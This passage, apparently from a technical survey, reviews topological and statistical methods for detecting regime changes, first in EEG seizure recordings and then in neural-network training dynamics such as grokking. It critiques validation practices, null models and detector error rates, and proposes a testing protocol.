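An epileptic seizure is a clear qualitative change in brain activity, and doctors can label when it happens. Researchers usually look for it in an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp.

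Piangerelli, Rucco and colleagues (2018), in *Topological classifier for detecting the emergence of epileptic seizures*, compared 33 one-hour recordings that contained a seizure with 33 that did not. They treated the signal from each of 23 channels as a curve and raised a threshold from its lowest point to its highest, recording when separate dips appeared and merged. They then calculated each channel's persistent entropy, which measures how even the dips' lifetimes are, and averaged it over the channels.

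The result separated the two groups with an area under the curve (AUC) of 97.2%. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen recording with a seizure ranks above a randomly chosen one without, so guessing gives 50%. Sample entropy, a standard measure of how unpredictable a signal is, gave 62.0%.

These figures probably overstate how well the method detects seizures. Piangerelli and colleagues classified whole recordings, and a seizure usually fills only a minute or two of an hour, so the classifier may be relying partly on differences in the rest of the hour. All the recordings came from children with severe epilepsy who were coming off medication, which could affect the EEG for hours or days. They also split the recordings at random into training and test data, so recordings of the same child could appear in both. An AUC for whole recordings does not give the number of false alarms per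 hour, which would be needed to assess a seizure monitor.

Sample entropy is also a weak baseline. The lifetimes in this method are essentially the heights of the signal's swings, so a histogram of those heights would be a more natural comparison. Frequency-band measures would be another, since seizures often make the EEG more rhythmic. *Hilbert-domain sub-band feature framework for EEG-based seizure detection* reports a mean accuracy of 99.04% for a linear classifier using such measures on data from the same hospital. That leaves little room for topology to improve on frequency bands, though it doesn't prove that frequency bands work better, because the tasks and scores differ.

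Later work uses more of the information in the EEG. *Automatic epileptic seizure detection based on persistent homology* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) builds Vietoris-Rips complexes from all the channels together and passes the resulting diagrams to an image classifier. *Persistent reachability homology in machine learning applications* (2025) addresses some of the earlier weaknesses by comparing the 30 seconds before a seizure with the first 30 seconds of the seizure, and subtracting a baseline taken from the first minute of the same recording. A classifier therefore gains much less from recognising the patient.

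*A Persistent Homology Pipeline for the Analysis of Neural Spike Train Data* (2025) compared topological features of a group of neurons with the responses of single neurons in 33 recording sessions. It found that the group could carry extra information about the stimulus. An ordinary classifier that uses all the neurons at once might also recover that information.

### Detecting seizures with recurrence analysis

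*Wave-function formalism for evolving neural dynamics* applies recurrence quantification to EEG segments recorded between, just before and during seizures. The table gives the means, and also standard deviations for the average diagonal line length, which measures how long the signal keeps retracing an earlier stretch.

| Measure | Between seizures | Just before | During |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrence rate | 0.10015 | 0.10016 | 0.10001 |
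| Determinism | 0.908 | 0.945 | 0.947 |
| Average diagonal length | 4.05 ± 0.41 | 5.25 ± 1.38 | 7.70 ± 2.23 |

The diagonals became longer before a seizure and longer still during it, which fits the idea that the brain's activity becomes more repetitive. Determinism also rose before the seizure but barely changed when it began.

The recurrence rate is almost exactly 10% in every group, as it would be if the threshold had been chosen to produce that rate. The differences between groups are at most 0.00015 but still highly significant (p < 0.001), which shows that a statistically significant difference can be far too small to matter.

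The paper's test statistics imply 150 segments in total, or about 50 per group, but segments from the same patient resemble each other, so the number of patients matters more. The means and standard deviations give a rough estimate of the error rates if the values follow a bell curve. The best balanced threshold on diagonal length would misclassify about 8% of segments when separating seizures from the periods between them, and about 25% when separating the moments just before a seizure from either seizures or ordinary periods. Early warning is therefore much harder than detection, even when the average difference looks clear.

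### Morse decompositions of model neurons

Neuroscientists appear to have used Morse decompositions only on mathematical models, not on recordings. *Topological-numerical analysis of a two-dimensional discrete neuron model* (2022) divides the parameter space of a two-variable model neuron into small boxes. For each box, it computes one decomposition, with Conley indices, that holds throughout the box. It treats the dynamics in two neighbouring boxes as equivalent if their recurrent sets match one to one. The resulting map shows the parameter settings at which the neuron's possible behaviour changes.

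This method requires the next state from many chosen starting points. The model's equations give this for any starting point, but a recording can't, because it follows one path through the states that the animal happened to visit, and researchers can't restart a brain from states they choose.

The same limitation affects how researchers interpret the torus. Many researchers believe that grid cells form an attractor network, in which connections between the cells pull activity back onto the torus after a disturbance. Persistent homology shows only that the activity lies on the torus. Gardner and colleagues think indirect evidence favours an attractor, mainly because the torus persists in sleep and across environments. They do not rule out that other mechanisms also contribute.

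### What carries over to artificial networks

The shuffled control used for brain recordings is easy to apply to neural networks. For a cloud with one point per prompt, it shuffles each unit's activations among the prompts, independently of the other units. This preserves each unit's range of values but breaks the relationships between units. The shuffled data must then go through every step of the preparation, including the choice of components and landmarks, because those steps can create structure. Passing this test would show that the units are coordinated, but not which shape they form or whether that shape affects behaviour.

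Topological results for language models also depend on how the data are prepared. Researchers must make similar choices of units, inputs, components and distances, and should report how the result changes when they vary each one. In the brain recordings, adding head-direction cells to a module of grid cells hid a torus that was clear without them, so a language model layer that mixes several kinds of unit could hide a simple shape in the same way.

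Artificial networks have large practical advantages over brains. A researcher can record every unit without electrode noise, repeat the same inputs at every checkpoint and train many copies from different random seeds, whereas Gardner and colleagues recorded from three rats. The researcher can also restart a network from chosen weights, which a Morse graph requires, or remove the structure that forms a loop and see whether behaviour changes.

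The main disadvantage is that researchers usually have no predicted shape, and no variable as simple as head direction, to compare the observed shape with. They can partly make up for this by designing inputs that vary in one known way. For example, prompts that differ only in the month they mention might produce a loop, and researchers could check the angle around it against the calendar. But this tests only the variable they chose, and the changes that matter most in fine-tuning may involve something else.

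## Testing a detected change against noise and simpler measurements

When researchers have no predicted shape to look for and see a topological summary jump during training, they first have to rule out noise and then check whether a simpler measurement would have shown the same change.

### What the stability theorem guarantees

If two clouds contain the same labelled points, and each pairwise distance differs by at most ε between the clouds, the stability theorem guarantees that the bottleneck distance between their persistence diagrams is at most ε. Moving each point by at most δ changes each pairwise distance by at most 2δ. Births and deaths therefore shift by at most 2δ, and only features with lifetimes of at most 4δ can appear or vanish.

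This holds because every edge and triangle present in the first cloud at scale r is present in the second by scale r + ε, and every one present in the second at r + ε is present in the first by r + 2ε. A loop that lasts from r to r + 2ε in the first cloud must therefore also exist in the second. For example, moving each corner of the unit square by up to 0.05 gives ε = 0.1. The square's loop has a lifetime of 0.414, which is more than 2ε = 0.2, so it must survive, and its birth must fall between 0.9 and 1.1.

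The theorem also implies that if the bottleneck distance between two checkpoints is 0.3, the distance between at least one pair of points changed by 0.3 or more. Tiny rounding errors therefore cannot be the cause.

A single outlier can greatly shorten a loop's lifetime. A ring of 197 evenly spaced points with radius 1 has a loop with a lifetime of about 1.70. Adding one point at the centre cuts this to about 0.97, because triangles with a corner there fill the ring as soon as the scale reaches 1. The added point is at distance 1 from every other point, so the theorem allows births and deaths to move by up to 2, more than the loop's whole lifetime. Dropping the most isolated points first, as Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues did with their filters, would remove this outlier.

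The theorem also gives only a weak bound on summaries that add up many features. Malhotra and colleagues' noise cloud had about 238 loops. If each loop's lifetime can change by 4δ, total persistence can change by about 950δ even if no loop appears or vanishes.

Stability also does not connect a diagram to behaviour. Gogulapati notes that a stable summary does not necessarily measure generalisation or give the same value for two equivalent sets of weights. Rescaling a ReLU unit can change the activations greatly without changing any answer, while a tiny change that crosses a decision boundary can turn a refusal into a harmful answer.

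### Loss of contrast in high dimensions

In a standard Gaussian cloud, every coordinate of every point is an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1. The squared distance between two points in d dimensions averages 2d. In 4,096 dimensions, a common width for a language model's activations, the points therefore lie about 90.5 apart, with a standard deviation of about 1. In two dimensions, they lie about 1.8 apart, with a standard deviation of 0.9. The spread shrinks from about half the typical distance in two dimensions to about 1% in 4,096, so near and far neighbours become hard to tell apart.

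Noise spread across many dimensions can hide a large structure, much as leftover memorisation can hide the circle in modular addition. A ring of radius 10 has a loop with a lifetime of about 17. Adding standard Gaussian noise in all 4,096 dimensions cuts this to about 1.6, not much more than the random variation in the distances, even though the ring's radius is ten times the noise's standard deviation in any one direction.

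Projecting onto a few principal components removes most of the noise if the structure lies in those components. Gardner and colleagues did this with grid cells and then replaced the distances with a measure of shared neighbourhoods.

Spectral distances are a more recent remedy of the same kind. They are computed from a graph that links each point to its nearest neighbours. Effective resistance, for example, treats every link as a 1-ohm electrical resistor, so two points are close if many short routes connect them. On a ring of 200 points, each linked to seven neighbours on either side, one stray link between opposite points cuts the shortest route between them from 15 links to one, but reduces their effective resistance by only about a third. The method still uses the noisy distances to choose neighbours, so it fails once noise has scrambled which points are neighbours.

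High dimensions also affect the path of the weights. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) analyses a random walk in a bowl, a rough model of a network that has finished descending. Each step adds noise and moves the walk a fraction α of the way back to the bottom. In many dimensions, the walk moves outwards until it is 1/√(α(2−α)) step lengths from the bottom, then wanders at that distance and never returns to the bottom. With α = 0.01, that distance is about seven steps, and two positions far apart in time are about ten steps from each other. A recurrence plot of the weights could therefore show no returns long after the run had settled.

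### Null models

Each null model keeps some properties of the real data and destroys others, so the choice determines what the test can rule out.

| Null model | What it keeps | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints in shuffled order | Every recorded state | The order in time |
| Matched Gaussian cloud | Number of points, mean and covariance | All other structure |
| Training on permuted labels | Inputs, network and settings | The link between inputs and labels |
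| Random walk with the same step lengths | The amount of movement | Any consistent direction |

Shuffling the checkpoints is the weakest of these tests because any run that converges smoothly will pass it, as the early peaks reported by Malhotra and colleagues showed. A Gaussian cloud used for comparison should match the data's covariance as well as its size and dimension, since real activations usually vary far more in some directions than in others, and this unevenness alone changes the diagram.

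A network that memorises permuted labels may need larger weights and more training steps than one that learns a rule, so the researcher should also compare weight size and the number of steps.

Shuffling can also be part of the detector. Prakash and Martin (2026) shuffle the entries of each weight matrix and compare the resulting spectrum with the one random matrix theory predicts for independent entries. They call the large outliers that remain "correlation traps". In very long grokking runs, these traps grew in number and size as test accuracy fell again, so they could be used to detect the onset of overfitting without training or test data.

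Random walks are the best control for plots of training trajectories. Researchers often project the weights onto their first two or three principal components and look for turns or loops. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein proved that a long random walk in many dimensions also gives a smooth curve in this projection. The kth component explains 6/(π²k²) of the variance, which is 61% for the first and 15% for the second. After t of n steps, the position along component k is proportional to cos(πkt/n). Plotting one component against another therefore traces a Lissajous curve, the figure that two regular oscillations produce together.

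Plotted on the first two components, this curve is a parabola that turns at exactly the middle of the run. Plotted on the second and third, it crosses itself and closes a loop, because the walk has the same projected position one-sixth and five-sixths of the way through the run. Both the turn and the loop come entirely from the projection. In a walk of 1,000 steps, the two points that coincide in the projection are actually about 26 step lengths apart.

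Real training also has a direction, which can be modelled by adding a constant drift to the random walk. The first principal component then follows the drift, while the others behave much as before. When Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein trained ResNet-50, a large image network, the principal components of its training path had variances resembling those of a random walk with drift. *How to visualize training dynamics in neural networks* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents principal components as a simple tool for finding phases of training. Plots of these components should be compared with plots from a simulated walk.

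Persistent homology avoids this illusion if the researcher uses the original distances. In a high-dimensional random walk, the distance between two positions depends almost entirely on the number of steps between them. The points therefore join up in order, as they would along a line, and no long-lived loop forms.

### Independent runs and repeated tests

Checkpoints from the same run are not independent measurements. If the values at neighbouring checkpoints have a correlation of 0.9, and the correlation fades steadily with the gap between them, 100 checkpoints determine an average about as precisely as five independent ones would. They also describe only one run. Testing whether a change occurs reliably requires runs with other random seeds, so the sample size for that test is the number of seeds.

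Gogulapati followed this rule for the main tests and labelled an archive of 4,500 correlations between topological changes and ordinary training measurements as exploratory. At a 5% threshold, about 225 of these correlations would look significant by chance even if each test were valid.

The number of tests grows quickly in any topological study. Five layers, two kinds of feature (components and loops) and four summaries give 40 series. If the series were independent and a researcher tested each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. Real layers are correlated, which usually makes this chance lower but hard to calculate. Testing every checkpoint separately raises the chance of a false alarm again.

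A Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.00125. With the sign-flip test that Gogulapati used, meeting that threshold requires at least 11 seeds, all with effects in the same direction. Choosing one main series in advance keeps the threshold at 0.05, which requires only six such seeds.

The researcher can also calibrate the alarm on whole control runs. This involves putting all 40 series on a common scale, finding the highest value that any series reaches in each control run, and setting the alarm threshold at the largest of these values. With 19 control runs, a new control run has a one-in-20 chance of exceeding this threshold, however strongly the series are correlated. This works only if the new run is comparable to the controls.

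Missing values can also bias a search for early changes. To save computing time, Gogulapati did not calculate the distance between two diagrams if either had more than 400 features. This left out 282 comparisons, 275 of them from epochs 0 and 1, so the data were least complete when an early change would have appeared.

### What simpler detectors have found

Measuring the gradient norm takes almost no extra compute, because training already computes the gradient. In the order-parameter study of misalignment, the norm peaked before behaviour changed, but Rao and colleagues found no reliable spike.

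Spectral entropy takes nearly as little compute. It applies the formula for persistent entropy to the variances of the activations along their principal directions, so it falls when a few directions come to account for most of the variance. In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026), one check on 512 inputs took about 8 milliseconds, and checking every 200 steps added less than 0.05% to the training time. The paper treats a value close to a critical threshold as a sign that grokking will follow within 1,000 steps. It also describes networks whose entropy fell below the threshold without any improvement on test data, so a collapse in entropy is not enough to identify generalisation.

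*Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026) tracks the gap between the dominant directions of recent weight updates and the rest. A change in this gap preceded grokking in all 24 runs with weight decay and in none of the 24 without it. However, knowing whether a run used weight decay would have separated the two groups equally well. The same kind of confounding affected the fractal dimension.

A hidden Markov model assigns each checkpoint to one of a few unobserved states. Each state has its own typical measurements and its own probabilities of leading to the others. *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) fitted such models to 14 simple statistics of the weights from 40 runs per task. On addition modulo 113, every run started in the same state, where it memorised the training data, but the runs took different routes to generalising. On the fastest route, the weight norm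 fell by 1.68 standard deviations straight after memorisation. On slower routes, it fell by either 0.59 or 2.08.

Hu and colleagues also found "detour" states, which some runs skipped. Visiting them was associated with slower learning. But on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, all 40 runs passed through the same states in the same order, with similar changes at each step. The model divides even smooth training into states, so a boundary between two states is not evidence of a change of regime. The statistics take little compute, but the method needs many runs, and Hu and colleagues used it to describe completed runs rather than to forecast.

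The local learning coefficient measures how quickly the region of low loss around a checkpoint shrinks as the allowed loss gets smaller. If the loss near a minimum is w², the weights with a loss below ε fill an interval whose length is proportional to ε^(1/2), so the coefficient is 1/2. For the flatter loss w⁴, it is 1/4. According to the post *stagewise development in neural networks*, this measure helped reveal hidden stages in two kinds of small transformer, a language model with 3 million parameters and a model with 50,000 parameters that learned to do linear regression from examples in its input. Estimating the coefficient takes more computation than calculating a norm, because it usually requires sampling many sets of weights around each checkpoint.

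Koopman methods describe a stretch of training by a linear rule that predicts each state from earlier ones. Patterns grow if the rule's corresponding eigenvalues have magnitude above 1 and decay if the magnitude is below 1. Reordering the neurons leaves the eigenvalues unchanged, which avoids one of the main problems with distances between weights.

Redman, Bello-Rivas and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Equivalent Training Dynamics*, used these eigenvalues to compare transformers that grok with transformers that do not. The eigenvalues already differed in the first 100 steps, when the two groups' test losses were almost the same. One pair indicated growth in the networks that would grok and a steady oscillation in the others. This suggests that a very early warning may be possible, but the researchers had prevented grokking by holding the weight norm constant, so the difference may reflect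 that constraint instead of a coming transition. Comparing grokking and non-grokking runs under the same training rule would show which explanation is correct.

Their results also show why the null model matters. They concluded that networks with 5 and 40 hidden neurons train differently, because the two groups' eigenvalues did not overlap. But when they shuffled the eigenvalues between the groups, 55% of the shuffles gave a distance at least as large as the real one. When they compared two image networks over the first 400 training steps, at most 4% of the shuffles did so in each 100-step window.

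Hennick and Corlouer propose another spectral early-warning signal in *From density matrices to phase transitions in deep learning* (2026). Truong cites the paper among the evidence for phase transitions in alignment.

Outside machine learning, the standard warning sign of a coming transition is rising variance. Near many bifurcations, a system recovers more slowly from each disturbance, so disturbances accumulate. If a fraction m of each disturbance remains after one step, the variance is 1/(1 − m²) times that of the noise, which is 1.3 times for m = 0.5 and 50 times for m = 0.99. Sevinchan, Roesch and Fan warn in *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (2026) that such indicators tend to fail when data are limited and the noise is correlated, conditions that are common in training. Recovery may also not slow when a run changes regime at fixed settings,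 because the training map itself has not changed.

### An alarm for grokking tested on new runs

In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) report a detector's errors in unusual detail. They trained small transformers on modular addition and recorded the log-probability of the correct answer for 100 fixed training examples at each step. They summarised these values as 19 quantiles and fitted a linear rule to each window of steps. The residual is the part of the quantiles' movement that the rule cannot reproduce. The detector raises an alarm when the residual exceeds ten times the run's baseline in two successive windows.

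They tested this rule on new seeds, with five runs that grokked and 12 that did not. The table compares it with two rules that require only one window above the threshold.

| Threshold | Grokking runs caught | False alarms | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times baseline | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 steps |
| 10 times baseline, twice in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 steps |
| 20 times baseline | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | not reported |

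The residual also had an AUC of about 0.93 for ranking grokking runs above the others. This is much better than the results in the table, but AUC covers all thresholds, and someone watching a run has to use one. At the chosen threshold, four of the ten alarms were correct, so an alarm raised the probability of grokking only from 29% to 40%. If only one run in 100 were going to change, the same error rates would make fewer than 2% of alarms correct.

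The lead time is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 142 to 2,426 steps. On another set of seeds, the same rule raised almost no alarms and detected none of the grokking runs. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the threshold is sensitive to the choice of runs.

The residual did pick out unusual moments. Adding the same small amount of noise to the weights changed the network's later course about three times as much in windows with a high residual as in windows with a low one. But halving the learning rate in response to an alarm did not reliably speed up training, and one of ten runs failed.

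### A validation protocol

A study of topological change could follow the same approach with better-matched controls:

1. Fix the behaviour tests and their thresholds in advance, and use only these to date when each change begins.
2. Choose one main summary, including its layer, inputs, distance and alarm rule. Use pilot runs for this and leave them out of the final test.
3. Train control runs in which the behaviour should not change. Match their learning-rate schedule, number of steps and length of training examples to those of the runs of interest, and use them to set the alarm threshold.
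4. Apply the fixed rule to new seeds, including new control runs, and if possible to a new dataset.
5. Report how many changes the rule missed, how many control runs set off an alarm, and the lead time of every correct alarm, including alarms that came late.
6. Apply a simple baseline to the same runs, with its threshold set to allow the same rate of false alarms, and report how much topology improves on it.

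The controls should include harmless training that still changes the model a great deal. Otherwise, a detector that responds to any change would pass. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) illustrates the problem with a signal for image networks. After a switch to very small batches, the signal moved long before the loss did, but it predicted an improvement in how well the network grouped images. *Feature Lottery?* also reports that its lead times come from one seed per condition and from thresholds chosen afterwards, so they need testing on more seeds.

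The number of control runs limits how low a false-alarm rate a study can claim. If none of 20 new control runs sets off an alarm, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. With 100 such runs and no alarms, the upper limit falls to 3%.

Evaluations should report missed changes alongside lead times. A detector that catches only one change in five, but very early, will have a long median lead time if the calculation excludes the four it missed. The lead time also needs to be longer than the gap between checkpoints and the time it takes to compute the summary.

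The best baseline depends on the purpose of the detector. In another comparison by Wang and colleagues, the highest weight norm reached in a run had an AUC of 0.98 for identifying runs that grok, while the highest residual had 0.41, worse than guessing. To compare timing, they used an earlier set of seeds to set both thresholds, allowing false alarms in half of the control runs. On new seeds, the residual detected 75% of the grokking runs, with a median lead of about 270 steps, while the norm raised no alarms. A topological study should therefore compare its measure with baselines for both identification and timing, and test whether adding topology improves the baseline. Adding topology did not improve the baseline on Fashion-MNIST.
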